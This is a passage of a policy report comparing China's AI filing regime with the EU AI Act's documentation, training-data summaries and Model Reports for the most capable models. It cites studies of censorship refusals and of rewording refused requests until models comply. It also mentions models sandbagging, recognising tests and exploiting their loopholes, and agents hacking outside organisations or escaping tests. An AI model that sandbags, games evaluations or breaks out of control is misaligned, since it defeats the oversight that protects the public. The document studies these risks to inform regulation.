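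The pace also raises a question about how closely officials examine each service. The 133 filings of September and October 2026 amount to more than two a day. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. That August, the head of the CAC promised to lower companies' costs. The regulator may since have hired more testers, spread the work over more provinces, or begun testing less. If officials now approve services after a quick look at the paperwork, the licence would in effect be a registration, but the published figures don't show whether this is happening.

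### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

The CAC's letters to companies would be the best evidence of how it uses the filing, but they aren't public. Researchers have instead studied how the models behave.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the foreign models refused more than 3 percent. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

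Regulation is the obvious explanation, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved it. They tested some alternatives. If Chinese models were weaker or more likely to refuse questions in general, they should also do badly on harmless questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least often, was also the only one of the four that predated the Interim Measures. This suggests that the rules had an effect, though ChatGLM may have been more open because it was developed at a university.

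The CAC itself has provided more direct evidence of state control. Pan and Xu quote its report on an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Companies changed what their products would output, and the regulator publicly counted this as a success. The campaign dealt with services already on the market, so it doesn't show what happens during a filing, but the same agency runs the filing system.

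*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests about China more often than the same requests about other places. It used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on eighteen topics. Each request had three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four leading Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about the foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

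The models also refused requests to mobilise people *in support of* the government more often (54 percent) than requests that merely criticised it (42 percent). This pattern makes much more sense if the concern is "social mobilization", the phrase that determines which services have to file, than if the filter exists only to protect the government's reputation.

Refusing 42 percent of requests for plain criticism is still stricter than the human censorship that political scientists have described on Chinese social media, where much criticism survives. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. Companies may find it safer to block too much, even when their models can tell the difference. The standard's 5 percent limit on needless refusals should discourage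 this, but each company chooses its own list of questions that its model should answer.

Counting only refusals can also understate the effect, because the models sometimes avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by giving heavily qualified advice. Such answers made up 23 percent of the total in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

The filing does not explain all of this. American models in the same experiment refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English (Osmonbekov, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Fortune, 2026). No Chinese official approved those models, so training data is a more likely cause. Chinese products also differ from one another. *What Large Language Models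 Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared refusals about political figures and found that some Chinese models refused more often when the figure was Chinese, but Baidu's popular Wenxiaoyan app did not.

The restrictions can also reach people abroad who download the model behind a filed Chinese service, if they are built into the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on R1's output. This suggests that DeepSeek built the censorship in during training and didn't rely only on a filter in its online service.

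### Whether the models resist dangerous misuse

A model that refuses to help with a petition might still help with a cyberattack. If the filing provided strong safety oversight, filed models should be hard to misuse, but the little evidence available suggests they aren't.

Liu and colleagues used an automated system to reword requests for help with authoritarian political tasks after models had refused them. The Chinese models eventually complied in 74.5 percent of the cases they had first refused in English. Claude and Gemini resisted the rewording much better, although other models had refused more often at first. The results are preliminary and concern political harms, not weapons. They suggest that a high refusal rate, which the filing standard measures, does not show how well a model resists a persistent user. The standard's refusal tests do not require testers to reword a refused request.

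The same study tested whether Chinese models, compared with American ones, are stricter about politics than about other harmful requests. The difference was 18 percentage points in the expected direction, but it could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when two of the American models were excluded. The study therefore does not show that Chinese developers restrict political content and neglect everything else.

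There is one Chinese test of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code out of a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which describes the test, concludes that China's current rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The institute's work shows that Chinese state bodies can test for dangerous abilities, but the filing standard doesn't require such tests.

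### What developers disclose about severe risks outside the filing

Chinese companies have made promises about severe risks, mostly through industry bodies. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed AI Safety Commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

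The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote are about what companies will do, not what they will disclose. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, both covered by the dropped clause in TC260-003. It hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests were sound or whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

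The most detailed public document is a framework for managing catastrophic risks, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger safeguards, and its "red lines" can halt development or release. The two organizations offer the framework as a model for other developers, who are not required to follow it.

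Government guidance has moved in the same direction. On September 14, 2026, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third edition in three years. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) observed that the 2025 edition already showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The new edition retains the principle of preventing loss of control and adds an appendix on managing AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The preface cites AI that has begun to improve itself, and calls for vigilance over whether AI could develop beyond what humans can foresee and control.

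The CAC almost certainly knows about all this, since it guided the work on AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and its data and technology centre helped draft the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But Morrison Foerster lists the framework among China's non-mandatory documents, so it does not by itself add a sixth attachment to a company's filing.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to close that gap by requiring tests for catastrophic risks and making leading developers maintain safety policies with thresholds fixed in advance. Part of this would fit easily into the existing procedure. Officials already collect test questions, set pass marks and question models before launch, and they could add questions about biological weapons if they had the experts to judge the answers. The timing is harder to fix, because a filing begins when a company wants to offer a service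 to the public, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

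## What the EU requires for every general-purpose AI model

The EU requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write a set of documents. The developer publishes one, offers another to companies that build on its model, and keeps the most detailed one in case a regulator asks for it. No official has to question an ordinary chatbot before its launch, and a company doesn't need a filing number to sell one.

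These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a hundredth of the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the duties cover many models that few people would call dangerous. Unlike China's filing requirement, they can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells or affects people's rights.

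According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the law as amended up to July 2026, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request
- provide information to companies that want to build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used to train the model

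### What regulators can ask for

*Annex XI* to the Act requires the technical documentation to cover at least the model's purpose, design and size, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, how much computation the training took and how much energy the model uses. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can record all this on a ready-made form. Those that don't sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Elon Musk's xAI has to do this because it signed only the Code's safety chapter.

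The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may receive each item. These are some of the main ones:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
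| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and chose the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
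| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |

The computation figure is probably the most useful for safety, because it largely determines whether a model falls under the stricter rules for systemic risk. Two significant digits are enough to show which side of the threshold a model is on. The parameter count, a rough measure of a model's size, is how many numbers the model learns in training.

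The form's recommended lengths add up to only about 3,000 words, including 20 for the model's architecture and 400 for the entire training process. It has no field for test results. Article 53 mentions the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI gives details of this item only for models with systemic risk, whose developers send the AI Office a separate safety report. For any other model, a regulator can learn from the form how much energy the training used, but not whether the model gives good advice on making explosives.

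Regulators also have to ask for the documentation. Under the Code, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only items strictly necessary at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative, so it may have seen some documents informally. If it didn't, regulators could have gone a year without seeing the documentation for a model launched in August 2025.

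The documentation may be more useful after an accident than before a launch. Developers that sign the Code must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so investigators could compare what a developer wrote at the time with what it said later.

Outsiders won't see any of this unless the developer chooses to publish it. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and to secure the documents against intruders. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form.

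### What companies that build on a model receive

A company building a recruitment tool on another company's model, for example, should get the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its developer forbids, the longest text it can take in and the software it needs. It also includes the types of data used to build the model and how the developer cleaned that data.

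A recruiter would also want to know whether the model treats women and men alike. Article 53 says the information should give these companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", but the form has no field for known weaknesses. The closest item describes which products the model is suitable or unsuitable for. Only regulators receive the developer's description of its steps to detect bias in the data. The small company can ask for more information if it needs it to use the model properly or to comply with the Act, and a developer that has signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days, but the developer can withhold trade secrets.

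These rules exist partly because of the Act's separate requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include products for hiring, health care and criminal justice. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The delay applies to the technical documentation for high-risk systems and the instructions their makers must give users. Shen and colleagues point out that these requirements include telling users about the datasets and recording how the maker collected and processed the data.

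The recruitment company therefore does not have to document its own tool until December 2027. Until then, national authorities will also have less reason to ask about the underlying model, because checks on high-risk systems are the Code's main example of why they would need that information.

### What open-source developers can leave out

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. To qualify for this exemption, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and they must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use.

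This exemption makes sense for some items on the form, because anyone can count the parameters of a published model or test how it behaves. But the parameters don't show how much energy the training took or how the developer chose the data, and an exempt developer doesn't have to record either.

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models need the full documentation. Every open-source developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. For an open model without systemic risk, that summary is the only account of the training data that Article 53 requires.

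### The summary of training content

Developers must use the template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) to write the summary. They must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they continue training the model on new data, they must update the summary at least every six months. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

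The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the others |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
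| Websites that the developer crawled (copied automatically) | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site and a list of the top 10 percent of domains |
| The developer's own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, and otherwise a description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. Under the rules in the table, an image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures can have a very short summary of its training data. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the deals they signed.

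The list of domains is the part most likely to help someone find their own work. A large developer that took material from a million websites must list the 100,000 that supplied the most content. That list will probably include a newspaper with a big archive but not an illustrator's personal site with forty drawings, even if the developer used them all. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions from people in the illustrator's position, but doesn't require it. Small companies need to list only 5 percent of the domains they took material from or 1,000, whichever is lower.

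Disclosures of training data size are even vaguer. For text, a developer picks one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of these disclosures, compared eleven models and found six in the top band and five in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters.

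The Commission says the summary should help people enforce their copyright and privacy rights. It also hopes the summary will support research, make markets more competitive and help companies check how diverse the data is. The Commission doesn't list preventing catastrophic harm as an aim, although researchers could use a summary to study risks from the data. The template includes a question about how the developer removed illegal content, such as child abuse images and terrorist material, but none about whether the developer left out legal but dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more infectious.

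The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office won't check whether a particular book or picture was in the training data.

### How many developers have published one

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began. They found four, from Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

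Developers published more summaries as the start of enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the search. On August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and 20 models that should have had one but didn't. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It includes summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, whereas in August the lab had found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The threat of fines seems the most likely explanation for the increase, though some developers may have needed the year to prepare.

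### What the summaries contain

Blankvoort and colleagues scored each summary on up to 242 points. They graded it separately for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can easily find and understand the information). The best summary in the first group was for Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's family of open models. It follows the template closely and fills in every field, even if only to say that a question doesn't apply. It scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness.

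A file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model was at the other end of the range, scoring 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness. Its structure resembled the template, but Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the required summary, so it may have been meant as something else. Whole sections were missing, and where Microsoft should have stated whether it had used public data, it wrote that it obeys the law on personal information.

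Most of the leading companies' summaries fall between these two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, although the AI Accountability Lab found that it matches the template's structure. Anthropic's summaries mostly have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The highest grades went to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias.

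By April, OpenAI (2026) had published a system card for GPT-5.5, its own account of how it trained and tested the model. The card describes the training data in a general paragraph that mentions public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before enforcement began. If the model was on sale in the EU in April, the summary was about three months late.

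OpenAI was quicker to publish a summary for its next major model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its information on the types and quantities of training data also applies to all later releases "in the model lifecycle". The Commission lets one summary cover several versions if their summaries would be identical, but it is hard to see how a company could know that about versions it hasn't trained yet.

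In August the lab complained about several omissions. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated editions. Mistral didn't name its crawlers, so website owners couldn't know which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Some companies also used their summaries to make marketing claims, a fairly clear example of using disclosure to gain legitimacy in the market.

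The lab's grades are stricter than the law because its researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who went further. A C therefore doesn't prove that a company broke the rules. The researchers also couldn't inspect anyone's training data, so they couldn't confirm that even a top-graded summary was true. A developer that used only licensed data can score well while disclosing little, as Bria did. The missing lists of websites are stronger evidence of a failure than the grades, because they don't depend on how anyone weighted the scores.

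### Whether data disclosure can achieve its aims

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Shen and colleagues, describes three gaps, or fallacies: the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap. These imply that even a perfectly completed template might not do what its supporters want.

The specification gap is the difference between a rule's purpose and the facts it requires developers to disclose. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel needs a way to search the training data for it. A list of datasets doesn't provide that, and no current law requires developers to offer such a search. Someone who wants to know whether the data represent the population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that wouldn't show whether the model behaves fairly, because a developer can correct for lopsided data by giving under-represented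 groups more weight during training, and a model trained on balanced data can still be unfair.

Shen and her co-authors rate the EU well above California on enforcement. The EU has a standard template, a responsible office and serious fines, while California's training-data law names no agency to enforce it. But the EU's Act doesn't explicitly give individuals a right to sue, and developers' false answers are hard to detect. Questioning the finished model can't reliably show what it was trained on, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, and can also produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data by piecing together fragments.

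The impact gap would remain even if every summary were complete and accurate. Customers can put pressure on a company only if they have an alternative, and most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get. A customer who objects to this may find that all the good models were trained the same way. Shen and her co-authors therefore want disclosures that journalists, academics and non-profits can interpret for everyone else.

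Supporters of the summaries agree that most of them are poor, but they blame the companies and the Commission's compromises. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, welcomes the template's broad scope and its categories of data, which resemble those Open Future had proposed. It objects that the Commission reduced the detail required, for example by replacing exact figures with wide ranges. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) criticises OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing major models without a meaningful summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, adds that well-funded companies should be able to do what much smaller developers have already done. The Apertus summary is good evidence for that, though a publicly minded project with open data risks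 less by publishing than a company being sued over its data.

Rights holders can reply more practically that knowing the crawled domains and the edition of Common Crawl would help them check whether a developer used their work, which also partly addresses the specification gap. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, accusing it of scraping users' comments to train its Claude models. A list of crawled domains would help a website in Reddit's position check its suspicions. Naming the edition of Common Crawl would help smaller creators too. Anyone can look through the archive, so a novelist who knew the edition could see whether it contained her pages. That comes close to the search that Shen and her co-authors consider necessary, and the developer would only have to add one line to a form. Finding her pages wouldn't prove that the developer trained on them, because developers filter the archive first,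 but it would give her a reason to ask. The AI Office can also notice that these details are missing without inspecting any training data.

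## The safety reports the EU requires for the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to look for large-scale risks in each model and reduce them, in addition to documenting the model. A developer that follows the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report and can launch the model the day it sends the report.

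### Which models and companies the rules cover

A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, the threshold for presumed systemic risk, or once the company knows it will. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model while it is still being trained. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. It needs that discretion because computation is only a rough guide to danger. With better training methods, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations.

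The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also had doubts about the threshold. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, they estimated that the chapter would matter to about 5 to 15 companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

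Meta did not sign the Code, so it must show the Commission in another way that it complies with the Act. It can choose its own format, but it can't know in advance what the Commission will accept. The main benefit of signing is predictability. CSET called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

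### The Framework and the timetable

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for all its models. The European Commission's text of the chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

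For each of these risks, the company defines measurable tiers of capability. One tier might cover models that speed up a trained biologist's work, and the next might cover models that can guide a novice through the same work. The Framework describes the safeguards required for each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Those forecasts could be very useful to a government because they concern models that don't exist yet.

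The company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch | Approves its Framework |
| Within five business days of that approval | Gives the AI Office the full Framework |
| By the launch | Gives the AI Office the Model Report |
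| At least every six months | Updates the report on its most capable models, unless an exception applies |
| At least every 12 months after launch | Reviews whether the Framework is adequate and whether it has followed it |

A company that uses all the time allowed can deliver its first Framework about a week before launch. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may launch with an interim Model Report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full test results, so the AI Office may not see those results until the public has been using the model for three weeks.

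Under the EU's timetable, the AI Office can intervene quickly after a model's launch but has no routine opportunity to do so beforehand. In China, by contrast, officials must accept a public chatbot's answers before it goes online.

### What a Model Report contains

The report begins with the model's architecture, abilities and training. The company must describe how people use the model, including any use inside the company to build or supervise other models. It must also provide the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

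The company must then justify accepting the risks. It has to explain its safety margin, which allows for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. The AI Office can then watch for these conditions after launch.

The company must report all test results that help explain the systemic risks, and how it ran and scored each test. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge them for themselves.

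Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but not to find rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of its test runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one such case is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. With 300 runs, it is about 95 percent. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would need one to find rare and severe behaviour. The company must also provide, without being asked, any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, though it decides which runs those are.

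Even honest results can mislead, because models can often recognise a test and, as Bengio and colleagues also report, increasingly exploit loopholes in it. The Code requires testers to use the best available methods to minimise such behaviour, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The requirement is sensible, but it can't ensure that those methods are reliable.

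The rest of the report covers the model's safeguards and their limitations, and security against theft of the model. A company must plan for theft by insiders and by outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Foreign intelligence services can be much stronger, and the Code leaves it to the company to say whether it expects attacks from them. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ.

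### What outside evaluators get

A signatory must also have independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, secure systems and, if they see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The signatory chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning, data on its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still know a lot about it, and a determined user may get past the refusal. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could use them to train its next model to pass the test.

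The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, including designing the tests, fixing faults in them and analysing the results. This is not a strict minimum, so a company could argue for less.

One of the two exceptions to outside testing applies when a company starts looking for testers early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

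The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no change that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office.

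This exception saves effort on models such as a smaller, cheaper version of an existing one. It could also let risk rise gradually, because a company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The wording seems to allow each new model, once it has its own Model Report, to serve as the reference for the next. Over several releases, small increases could add up to a large one without any outside test before launch.

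The evaluators' reports go into the Model Report as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators control what they publish. After launch, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. For outsiders, this access may be the most valuable promise in the chapter, because it can produce evidence that doesn't come from the company.

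### What the public gets

A signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". It can also omit from its summaries material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

The full report and the required summary differ a great deal:

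| Subject | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary, where necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for accepting the risks | Detailed justification, safety margins and the conditions that would undermine it | High-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Tests | All relevant results, methods, scoring and random samples | No separate requirement |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and the access and resources they had | No separate requirement |
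| Safeguards and security | Every measure, how it meets the requirements and the limits of the safety measures | High-level description |
| Plans for the next six months | High-level description | No separate requirement |

Companies can publish more, and many do in their system cards. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office.

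That describes the subject matter fairly but understates what the AI Office should receive. On training data, the Model Report may add little to the general paragraph in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, since the Code asks only for a high-level description. The larger difference is in material a company has little reason to publish, such as the conditions under which its safety argument would fail or the details of its defences against theft.

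The word "necessary" gives companies considerable discretion, and the Code doesn't settle how to interpret it. A company could argue that the AI Office and the evaluators already know enough to manage the risk. A university laboratory could reply that it can't look for mistakes in an assessment it has never seen.

### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office could receive reports from the start but couldn't enforce the underlying duties until a year later, on August 2, 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers by article. The last column of the table below shows the known uses of these powers up to early December.

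| Article | Power | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Formal requests since August 24 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a company to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though the Commission has warned of recalls |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

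The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. This partly makes up for the AI Office's having to rely on what the company tells it. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards in reply to a formal request risks a fine even if the model never harms anyone.

In its first requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, as Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release.

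A good Model Report would already answer much of this, so the requests suggest that some companies hadn't sent an adequate one or hadn't signed the Code. Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them supports that reading. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

The Commission took a harder tone in September after reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with other organisations' systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that it had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

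Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

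This is the best evidence so far of safety oversight under the EU rules. Officials read what the companies had sent, judged it inadequate and used a legal power to get more. But they did so only after the break-ins, and no Model Report is publicly known to have led the AI Office to delay or change a launch.

Such an example might exist but remain secret. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", in which it checks compliance and clarifies questions, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Engineers may speak more freely in these meetings than in a reply that could lead to a fine, but outsiders can't see the results.

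### Access to models that the US government restricts

The most capable models mostly come from American companies, and the US government can cut off Europe's access to them. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its two most powerful models on June 12, 2026, after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds. The order affected users in Europe and elsewhere. EU official Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

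One of the two models was Mythos 5. Cornelißen reports that by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and the companies may have given it access voluntarily, but an EU body could still examine the models directly instead of relying on a report.

The public doesn't know what the AI Office received about Mythos 5. If Anthropic placed the model on the EU market before the order, the Code required a Model Report. A model that never reaches the EU market doesn't need one, even if someone could use it from abroad to attack European hospitals.

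The Code also allows companies to redact parts of a Model Report where national security laws require it. If US law classified the passages on cyberattacks, an American developer could therefore leave them out of the report it sends to the AI Office and still comply fully with the Code, even though European officials might need those passages most.

### Whether the duty starts too late

The October investigation also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a model still being tested may fall under that exclusion. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on the question.

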